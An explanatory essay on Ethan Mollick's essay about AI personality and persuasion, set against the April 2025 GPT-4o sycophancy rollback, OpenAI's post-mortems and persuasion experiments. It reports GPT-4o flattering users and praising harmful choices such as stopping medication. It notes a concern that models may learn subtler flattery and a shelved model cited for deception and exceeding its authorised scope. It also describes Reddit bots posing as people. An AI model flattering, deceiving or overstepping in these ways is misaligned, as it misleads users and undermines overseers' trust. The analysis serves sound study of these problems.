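# Ethan Mollick's "Personality and Persuasion" and the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

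## The GPT-4o update and what Mollick argued from it

*Personality and Persuasion* is an essay by Ethan Mollick about how an AI system's manner affects the people who talk to it. Mollick published it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, on 1 May 2025, days after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. He is an associate professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. According to his Wharton profile, he co-directs the school's Generative AI Labs and studies how AI affects work, entrepreneurship and education.

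The update changed GPT-4o, then the standard language model in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and finally retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the merits support. The replies people posted online in late April 2025 were crude examples. Gerken's BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT about coming off their medication and got the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on that case. Another user described steering a trolley into several animals to save a toaster, and the reply praised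 the decision. On his blog page *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, Willison highlighted a plan to sell, literally, "shit on a stick". GPT-4o called the plan genius, and the user who posted the reply on Reddit said the chatbot had also recommended putting $30,000 into it.

People chose these screenshots because they were funny or alarming, so the screenshots show that the model could produce such replies but not how often it did. But OpenAI later wrote that, besides praising users, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

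### How a company sets a model's manner

Mollick uses "personality" to mean the lasting tone and manner of a model's replies. Companies design some of it, but training also produces traits that nobody planned. OpenAI explained the training in its second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant through further training, called post-training. The model first learns from sample answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to prompts, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The scores come from reward signals, which may separately measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's engineers choose the signals and their weights, which shape how the finished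 model behaves. Giving more weight to a signal that rises with agreement can therefore make a model more agreeable in all kinds of conversations, even though no engineer wrote an instruction to flatter.

A company can change a model's manner more quickly by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, than by retraining it. Willison compared the wording before and after OpenAI's first repair. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added in a correction that OpenAI had confirmed the old phrase did not cause the problem, and that the new prompt was a stopgap while the company restored the earlier model. The old wording had briefly seemed to be the cause, partly because Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written that the original system message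 had "unintended behavior effects".

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported. In its release notes for 25 April, OpenAI listed better use of saved memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Such adjustments were routine, and OpenAI had listed more emoji in January 2025 and fewer in March in the same notes.

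Complaints spread over the weekend, and Altman conceded that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) dates his statement to Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours.

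OpenAI published its first post-mortem, a short account of what went wrong and what it would change, on Tuesday 29 April. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised changes to its training, system prompts and testing. Willison found the post "relatively thin". Mollick's essay appeared on Thursday 1 May, and OpenAI's detailed post-mortem on Friday 2 May.

Mollick therefore wrote before the detailed account of how OpenAI had tested the update and why it had released it. He relied on the short post-mortem and on what OpenAI had said in Reddit chats and private conversations. He reported that the flattery was a mistake and that it came at least partly from overreacting to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

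### The argument of the essay

In One Useful Thing Mollick moves from the incident to a forecast about persuasion. The argument comes down to six claims.

1. An update that the lab thought minor changed the model's behaviour across millions of users.
2. Users have personal relationships with these systems. They reacted to the change, in Mollick's comparison, as if a friend had suddenly started acting strangely.
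3. The labs are still working out how to make a model's personality consistent.
4. People will prefer an appealing answer to a correct one. Mollick's example is a chatty test version of Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, whose nonsensical riddle beat a dull but correct one in a public vote.
5. AI can persuade without any personality, by fitting facts and arguments to the individual. Here he relies on experiments in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and did better than human debaters.
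6. A likeable personality joined to tailored argument will produce artificial persuaders in sales, politics, customer service and education. They will be everywhere, and people will not be able to tell.

OpenAI confirmed within a day that it had underrated the update. It wrote in the detailed post-mortem that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected "a fairly subtle update". One lesson it drew was that no launch is small. The flattery predated 25 April, however. Mollick describes a steady trend that the update amplified, and notes that GPT-4o was far more sycophantic than o3, another OpenAI model, even before the change. Altman's remark about "the last couple" of updates fits this. The change that weekend looks like a jump in a tendency that earlier tuning had already produced.

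Mollick gives less evidence for the comparison with a friend. He presents it as his reading of the public reaction and cites no survey or count of users.

The hardest step to support in Mollick's argument is the one from liking a model to being persuaded by it. He reports that rational argument, not manipulation, changed people's minds about conspiracy theories, and he stresses that AIs "do not need personalities to be persuasive". If well-chosen facts are what persuade people, a warm manner might add a great deal, add nothing, or put people off. Only one of the studies he cites combines personality with persuasion, an experiment on Reddit in which AI accounts posed as people with invented backstories. Mollick says that it gives "some hints" and warns that it had been neither peer-reviewed nor published.

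Mollick frames all this with a prediction by Altman. On 25 October 2023, in a post reproduced on the University of Birmingham's page *Super-persuasive AI*, Altman wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes", which Mollick quotes and calls an understatement. Lee (2023) covered the prediction for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Mollick calls the post prophetic and thinks recent research suggests it may be coming true. But Altman's prediction concerned the order in which two abilities would arrive. He gave no date and did not mention personality, and a model that persuaded people with dry, accurate, well-aimed facts would fulfil the prediction just as well as a charming one. Evidence that AI persuades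 better than people do would not, on its own, show that charm played any part.

Mollick is more cautious than the word "prophetic" suggests. He says he does not know whether these systems will be superhuman persuaders. He writes that small changes to a model's character can reshape conversations and relationships, but only "potentially" human behaviour.

### Vendy, the lemonade seller

To illustrate his point, Mollick built a chatbot called Vendy, a friendly vending machine. Vendy is a GPT, OpenAI's name for a version of ChatGPT that a user has customized with their own instructions. He had linked to the first version under an earlier post in One Useful Thing, as "a mockup of a persuasive vending machine", and he updated it for the 2025 essay. The visitor plays someone who wants water, but Vendy's secret goal is to sell lemonade. It asks the visitor about themselves and uses the answers to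 suggest, in a warm and personal way, that they really need lemonade.

Vendy makes the forecast easy to picture by combining a likeable manner with an argument fitted to the individual in one short conversation. Mollick does not present it as more than an illustration, and he would not call it superhuman. He kept it a little cheesy on purpose, partly because of OpenAI's guardrails and partly because of what he calls his own squeamishness. It is also easy to defeat. One reader commented on the essay at One Useful Thing that Vendy dropped the sale and agreed to water after the reader mentioned a lemon allergy.

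Nobody counted how many visitors chose lemonade, and a count would not have settled much, because the machine combined a warm personality with a tailored pitch and the design could not separate their effects. A proper test would randomly assign people to one of four machines: two warm and two curt, with one of each tailoring its pitch and the other giving everybody the same one. If the warm machines sold more lemonade than the curt ones with the same kind of pitch, personality would account for some of the persuasion. If only the tailoring made a difference, the result would undercut the part of Mollick's forecast about personality, which is what connects it to the GPT-4o episode.

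### What nobody measured

In the last week of April 2025, GPT-4o's replies visibly changed and users reacted, but nobody measured whether users' beliefs changed. OpenAI had recorded ratings, preferences and patterns of use in its trials before the release, and the reports afterwards consisted of screenshots and complaints. The episode is therefore good evidence that tuning changes how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence about whether people trust a model that flatters them. It included no test of whether a pleasant personality makes a model more persuasive.

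The essay also passes over the difference between agreeing with people and changing their minds. In the reported cases, the model went along with something the user had already said. The person on Reddit had decided to stop the medication before ChatGPT praised the decision. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and received enthusiastic encouragement. Vendy, by contrast, tries to move visitors away from what they want, and GPT-4 tried to talk people out of their beliefs in the experiments on conspiracy theories. Flattery like that of the April update could harden a belief or speed up a bad decision, and that may well be the more serious danger. But it is a different effect from changing someone's mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

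Users began to complain within two days of the full release, and many of them joked about it. The writer Tim Urban, whom Nolan quotes, pasted chapters of his manuscript into what he called "Sycophantic GPT" and reported that he now felt like Mark Twain. Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, guessed that flattering answers probably win when people compare two replies side by side, but that users hate flattery once it is everywhere. People had noticed the flattery and were mocking it on social media by the weekend, which counts against reading the episode as covert influence.

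However, the complaints came only from people who minded the flattery. Someone who enjoyed the praise, or took it for a fair judgement of their business plan, had no reason to post a screenshot. The April update was also unusually blatant. Another commenter at One Useful Thing argued that AI systems had been flattering people all along and that OpenAI had only made the flattery strong enough for everybody to notice. If Mollick is right that GPT-4o had been growing more sycophantic for some time, most users lived with the milder version without a comparable outcry. They may have stayed quiet because the milder flattery had no effect on them, or because it worked. Distinguishing these explanations requires a control group and a record of what people believed before they started talking to the model.

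## How OpenAI explained the failure, and where Mollick's reading differs

OpenAI attributed the episode to mistakes in how it used feedback and tested the result. In its 29 April post, it said it had adjusted GPT-4o's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective", but had failed to account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can give a reply a thumbs-up and realise a month later that it was bad advice. The company said it would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure that.

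Much of the post was about user control. OpenAI argued that one default personality could not suit every ChatGPT user. Users could already write custom instructions, and the company promised to let them also correct the model during a conversation and choose among several default personalities. It was also exploring ways to let a wider public influence the defaults.

Willison's complaint that the post was thin seems fair. OpenAI admitted to giving feedback too much weight, but did not describe the tests the update had passed or explain why it released the update. Willison thought it more notable that OpenAI had published anything at all. He was "delighted" by the longer post of 2 May, which reminded him of a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service goes down.

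### What went wrong in training

By the time of the longer post, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers often test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations with the same person) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

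One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the company believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight it carried.

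Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's two posts are not quite consistent on this. On 29 April it described the ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but on 2 May it described them as an additional signal that the update had introduced. Perhaps it had used them in some other way earlier.

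An invented example shows how user ratings can change what a model learns. Suppose training scores each reply as a weighted average of a primary signal and user ratings. An honest reply gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the flattering one scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, so training favours the honest reply. If the weight rises to 0.4, training favours the flattering reply, which scores 0.72 against 0.64 for the honest one.

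| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The two replies score the same when the weight on ratings is 2/7, or about 0.29. Suppose the weight starts at 0.20 and engineers are considering two changes that would each raise it by 0.05. The honest reply wins when they test either change alone, but the flattering reply wins when both are made. In this way, changes that look harmless separately can be harmful together. Real training uses more signals and many prompts, and the weight at which the flattering reply wins would vary by prompt, so a whole model would probably shift more gradually than this one pair of replies. Nobody outside OpenAI can put real numbers into the example, because the company has not published the weights it uses.

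### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before releasing a new version, OpenAI ran safety evaluations and offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared questions. Experienced staff also spent time talking with the model, in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use.

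The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model, so a model that flattered well-meaning users could easily pass. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

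The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model despite these subjective warnings because of the users' response, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then counted the same kind of rating in the test. A model trained to get a thumbs-up will tend to do well on that measure whether it helps users or flatters them. The testers' unease was valuable because it did not depend on user ratings.

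### HH, GG and the question of intent

Employees later gave a less flattering account of the decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

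Engineers had built many candidates for the April update, and OpenAI tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores with users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests, but had not said that daily return counted in this version's favour. By April 2025, the return rate had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

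The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected to HH. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it felt off, and the team found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, although it acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Both accounts could be literally true if OpenAI did not count the Slack discussion as part of the testing. But OpenAI's post suggests that testers felt a vague unease, while the employees described a team that had identified and named the problem.

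The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left some in place. OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". That version, GG, dated from late March and may well have been more balanced than HH, but it was one of the updates that Altman had just called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because the model would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG's remaining sycophancy supports Mollick's observation that the April update amplified a trend already under way.

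Mollick reported OpenAI's assurance that the flattery was not an intentional attempt to manipulate users' feelings. Nothing in the investigation contradicts this, and none of the employees it quotes describes a plan to flatter anyone. But OpenAI deliberately favoured a version that people came back to, after its own staff had objected to how that version behaved. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Sometimes it does, but HH's higher rate of return could not distinguish usefulness from flattery. OpenAI's denial covers only its intent to manipulate, and not whether it would release a flattering model because people kept using it, as it did in April 2025.

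### Two readings of the same mistake

Mollick and OpenAI both name users' ratings as a cause of the failure, and both concluded that an update the company had thought minor was not minor. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". Mollick uses his story of the nonsensical riddle that won a vote to make a related point about how easily an appealing manner sways people's judgement.

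OpenAI and Mollick disagree about what kind of problem the sycophancy was. OpenAI treated it as a failure of testing followed by a bad launch decision. Most of its remedies were changes to its own procedures: tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for volunteers, more weight for hands-on testers, and fuller release notes. The harms it named in its longer post affect individual users and include emotional over-reliance, damage to mental health, and risky or impulsive action. OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common within a year.

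In One Useful Thing, Mollick mentions the danger to people with delusions only briefly, as something that worried observers, then turns to persuasion. Better tests at OpenAI would not stop a business or a political campaign from using a likeable model to persuade people. He asks instead for "technological solutions, education, and effective government policies", without saying which policies. OpenAI does not discuss this kind of persuasion in either post, and Mollick says little about how OpenAI tests and releases a model.

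OpenAI's promise of user control addresses its own concern more than Mollick's. A ChatGPT user who dislikes flattery might choose a drier personality and largely solve the problem OpenAI had identified. But Mollick, not the visitor, chose the personality of Vendy, his lemonade-selling chatbot, and a business would likewise choose the personality of any chatbot it set up to sell something.

Mollick concluded that people shape AI personalities through their preferences, and that those personalities will increasingly shape people's preferences in return. OpenAI's account supports the first claim, since the thumbs-up signal is a clear case of users' preferences shaping a personality. The post-mortems contain no evidence about the second.

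### How small was the update?

Whether the episode supports Mollick's claim about small changes depends on the sense in which the update was small. OpenAI gave it little publicity, but it involved new post-training and several changes at once, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that such updates took a tremendous amount of effort. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's personality updates as "major". The invented example above shows that a signal with little weight in training can be enough, and the new signal may have had little weight, but this is a guess.

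The old wording of the system prompt had not caused the flattery, and OpenAI's small change to it that Sunday was only a stopgap. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, OpenAI noted that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact" than changes in post-training.

The episode is good evidence that a company can badly misjudge the effect of a substantial retraining, but weaker evidence that a few words can transform a model. This matters for Mollick's forecast because most businesses that build a chatbot on somebody else's model will write instructions for it rather than retrain it. The Vendy example suggests that instructions are enough to create a recognisable character, but the April update does not show how much influence such a character would have.

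### What became of the promises

OpenAI delivered the choice of personalities in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. The four new options were Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that all of them met its internal standard on sycophancy.

OpenAI also began to measure sycophancy and train against it, scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal for GPT-5. It then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad reply. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI's launch announcement described this as a fall from 14.5% to less than 6%.

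OpenAI designed the prompts in this test to elicit flattery, so the 14.5% figure for GPT-4o is not its rate in ordinary conversations. The test also used the August version of GPT-4o, not the April update. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no starting rate for those trials, so it is unclear how common sycophancy remains. Still, both measurements show a large improvement.

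*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, grants that forcing flattery to be subtler is a big improvement in the short term, but warns that a model trained against noticeable flattery may learn to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, the scores would not reveal this.

Later evidence gives the objection some support. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 language models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. Of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception, six had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Newer models, for example, mostly no longer abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But praise that follows the user's own preference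 had grown stronger than in the original research. An easily recognised form of sycophancy has therefore faded while one that is harder to spot has increased. This is roughly what the commentary feared, although Queen and Zou did not test whether training against flattery was the cause.

OpenAI's statement about memory has held up less well. In May 2025 the company wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested for such an increase. The researchers had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, with an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic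 if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered both with and without information about the student. The largest increases in sycophantic replies came from a memory profile, a short summary of the student's conversations. It raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. For the same three models, the full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that accompanied the profile may have mattered more than what the model knew about the student. Llama 4 Scout's rate instead rose 25 points with full conversations and did not change significantly with profiles. The rate for GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, did not change significantly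 with either.

The study found that user profiles made several models, including one of OpenAI's, substantially more agreeable, whereas OpenAI had reported no evidence that memory broadly had this effect. This does not prove OpenAI wrong about GPT-4o, because the study used that model only as the judge and tested profiles the researchers had built, not ChatGPT's memory feature. The result for GPT-5.1 is encouraging because it suggests that a model can have a memory without becoming more agreeable.

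Memory also matters to Mollick's argument. A commenter on his essay argued that a model's suggestions are compelling because it remembers a user's preferences and past arguments. Jain and colleagues tested something close to this by asking two of the models to explain political policies. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. However, the models used this information to agree with the student, while Mollick's argument is about AI that would use it to change the student's mind.

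OpenAI's promise to value long-term satisfaction is harder to check. The company conceded at the launch of GPT-5 that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied, and some users complained that the new model was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley told staff in October 2025 that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI may have kept this target separate from the model's reward signal, but the commercial pressure that had favoured HH was still there six months later.

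OpenAI's most ambitious promise was to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting what it had done.

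OpenAI kept its word when it shelved Astra, because deception was on the list of blocking concerns it drew up in May 2025. Personality was also on the list, but flattery played no part in the decision. The decision was easier than the one about HH because Astra had failed tests that OpenAI already had, whereas HH had good numbers and only the testers objected. OpenAI promised to side with the testers the next time that happened, but the Astra case doesn't show whether it would.

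## What experiments on AI persuasion show

Mollick bases his forecast about persuasion on experiments unrelated to the GPT-4o update. In most of them, researchers recorded what people believed before and after talking with a model, but nobody did this for the users ChatGPT flattered in April 2025.

### Facts against conspiracy theories

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the experiment on conspiracy beliefs in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the belief over three rounds of conversation, and participants rated the statement again. The effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations were unusually large for an attempt to correct such beliefs.

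Mollick writes that beliefs were still weaker "even three months later", but the follow-up took place after two months, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Mollick says the study has been replicated, and the result has continued to hold up. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (August 2026) reports that belief fell by 7.9 points more among people who talked with a chatbot than in a control group. About 12% of the chatbot group went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group.

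Mollick also cites a follow-up study on why the conversations work. The current version, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), removed possible causes one at a time. The first of its two experiments had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original design | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
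| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the original. There the model used more stories and appeals to empathy, which were much less persuasive. The experiment could have missed moderate differences between the other versions, because each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least six or seven points.

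In the second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4. The single message had most of the effect of the full conversation, even though it gave the model little chance to build rapport.

Mollick was therefore right that the persuasion came from rational argument. But he also credits the model's ability to tailor its facts to each person's beliefs, and all of these versions kept that tailoring. Even the single message responded to the reasons the participant had given. The study shows that facts matter a great deal, but it didn't test how much less persuasive the same facts would be in a standard leaflet.

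A likeable manner might still help indirectly, by making people trust the model. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the drop in belief, compared with a control group, grew by about two points with each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even people with low trust lowered their belief by almost 11 points more than the control group. The researchers measured trust but did not try to change it, so the result does not show that a friendlier model would be more persuasive.

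### The 81.7% figure

Mollick next cites a study in which GPT-4 debated people. He writes that GPT-4 raised "the chance of someone changing their mind" by 81.7% compared with a human opponent. The number comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a preprint with 820 participants. But the preprint reported 81.7% higher odds, which is a much smaller difference than an 81.7% higher chance.

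The published version, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 participants and put the increase in the odds at 81.2%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If GPT-4 and a human were equally good, each would be more persuasive half the time, leaving out ties, and the odds would be 0.5/0.5, or 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812, which means GPT-4 was more persuasive 1.812/(1 + 1.812), or 64.4%, of the time. Raising the probability itself by 81.2% would have given about 91%. The study's margin of error is wide, from about 56% to 72%.

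These figures apply only to GPT-4 when it had personal information about the participant. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a human or AI opponent, a topic and a side to argue. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after a debate of about ten minutes. Without the personal information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the information than without it, as Mollick correctly reports.

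The study does not establish that tailoring gave GPT-4 its advantage. The published paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it, but that result came from a calculation error. In September 2026, the *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The information may well have helped, since the best estimate is still 48.7% higher odds, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. Mollick could not have known this in May 2025, but his claim that customized arguments are "one of the secrets" of AI persuasion has less support than it appeared to have.

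The debates also provide little evidence that charm persuades people. GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and facts, while the human debaters told more stories and expressed more support and trust, so the humans should have had the advantage if warmth were decisive.

### Invented people on Reddit

The experiment on a Reddit debate forum comes closest to Mollick's forecast, because the AI accounts had made-up personalities as well as arguments. The University of Zurich's ethics committee approved it, but the researchers did not tell the forum's users, so the users could not consent. According to One Useful Thing, the anonymous researchers ranked their bots in the 99th percentile of all users and the 98th percentile of the forum's best debaters. They said this approached thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI.

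A percentile ranks the bots against other commenters on the forum but doesn't measure how much anyone's opinion changed. If most commenters rarely change anyone's mind, a bot could reach a high percentile with modest success. The figures also come from an extended abstract, which is weak evidence for a claim about existential risk.

An invented life story also differs from a pleasant manner, because a bot that claims to have lived through the thing under discussion gives readers false testimony, which they may reasonably treat as evidence. Mollick mentions no comparison between bots with and without backstories, so the rankings cannot show what the personalities contributed.

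### Two versions of GPT-4o

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025, seven months after the essay. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 positions on political issues. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the average difference between these people's opinions afterwards and those of a control group, on a scale of 0 to 100.

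Two of the models were versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training. The August 2024 version had a persuasive effect of 8.62 points, and the 27 March 2025 version had an effect of 11.76 points. Subtracting these figures gives a difference of 3.14 points, but a direct comparison of the two versions put it at 3.50. That is more than the 3.19 points the researchers predicted would come from training a model with 100 times more computing power.

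This strongly supports Mollick's view that tuning a model can change its influence on people. The March version may be GG, the late-March model that OpenAI restored after withdrawing the sycophantic update, but the only evidence for this is that the dates are similar. Differences between companies' models also support his view. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

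However, post-training changes much more than personality, including how many facts a model offers and how willing it is to make false claims. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower in the March version of GPT-4o than in the August one. The March version's lead in persuasion was also largest when the researchers told both models to focus on facts and evidence. This suggests that it was better at supplying information, or at least things that sounded like information, though a more appealing manner could also have contributed.

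Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasive strategies more directly by giving the models different instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out and listens to the other person's views, did worse than the simple instruction. This suggests that Vendy, Mollick's lemonade seller, might not gain from beginning by asking visitors about themselves, although selling a drink is different from arguing about politics, and a model told to listen first may have had less time left for its arguments.

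Information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation, explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the study's conditions. Among models that companies had tuned themselves, it explained 75%. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could account for part of this relationship.

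The claims did not have to be true to persuade. When the March GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehood itself does not seem to have helped, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. AISI, which co-led the study, suggested in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

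Personalization, meaning giving the model information about the user so that it could tailor its arguments, added only 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. The researchers tried several methods, none of which added more than one point. Some gave the model only the person's initial opinion and reasons, while others added details such as age, education and party, or used them in training. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, similarly found that messages aimed at the individual had little advantage over one generic message.

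These results seriously weaken Mollick's claim about tailoring, but they do not disprove it. Models without personal information could still respond to what people wrote, and answering someone's actual objection is also a kind of tailoring. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance. The back-and-forth may have caused this, or the model may simply have had room to say more. The study does show that knowing a person's background beforehand adds little.

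Businesses can benefit from this kind of tuning without a leading model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's opinion most, then sent that reply. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, about as persuasive as the August GPT-4o. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal rewarded replies that users liked, and a company could use the same general approach to reward replies that make people buy.

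### Against champion debaters

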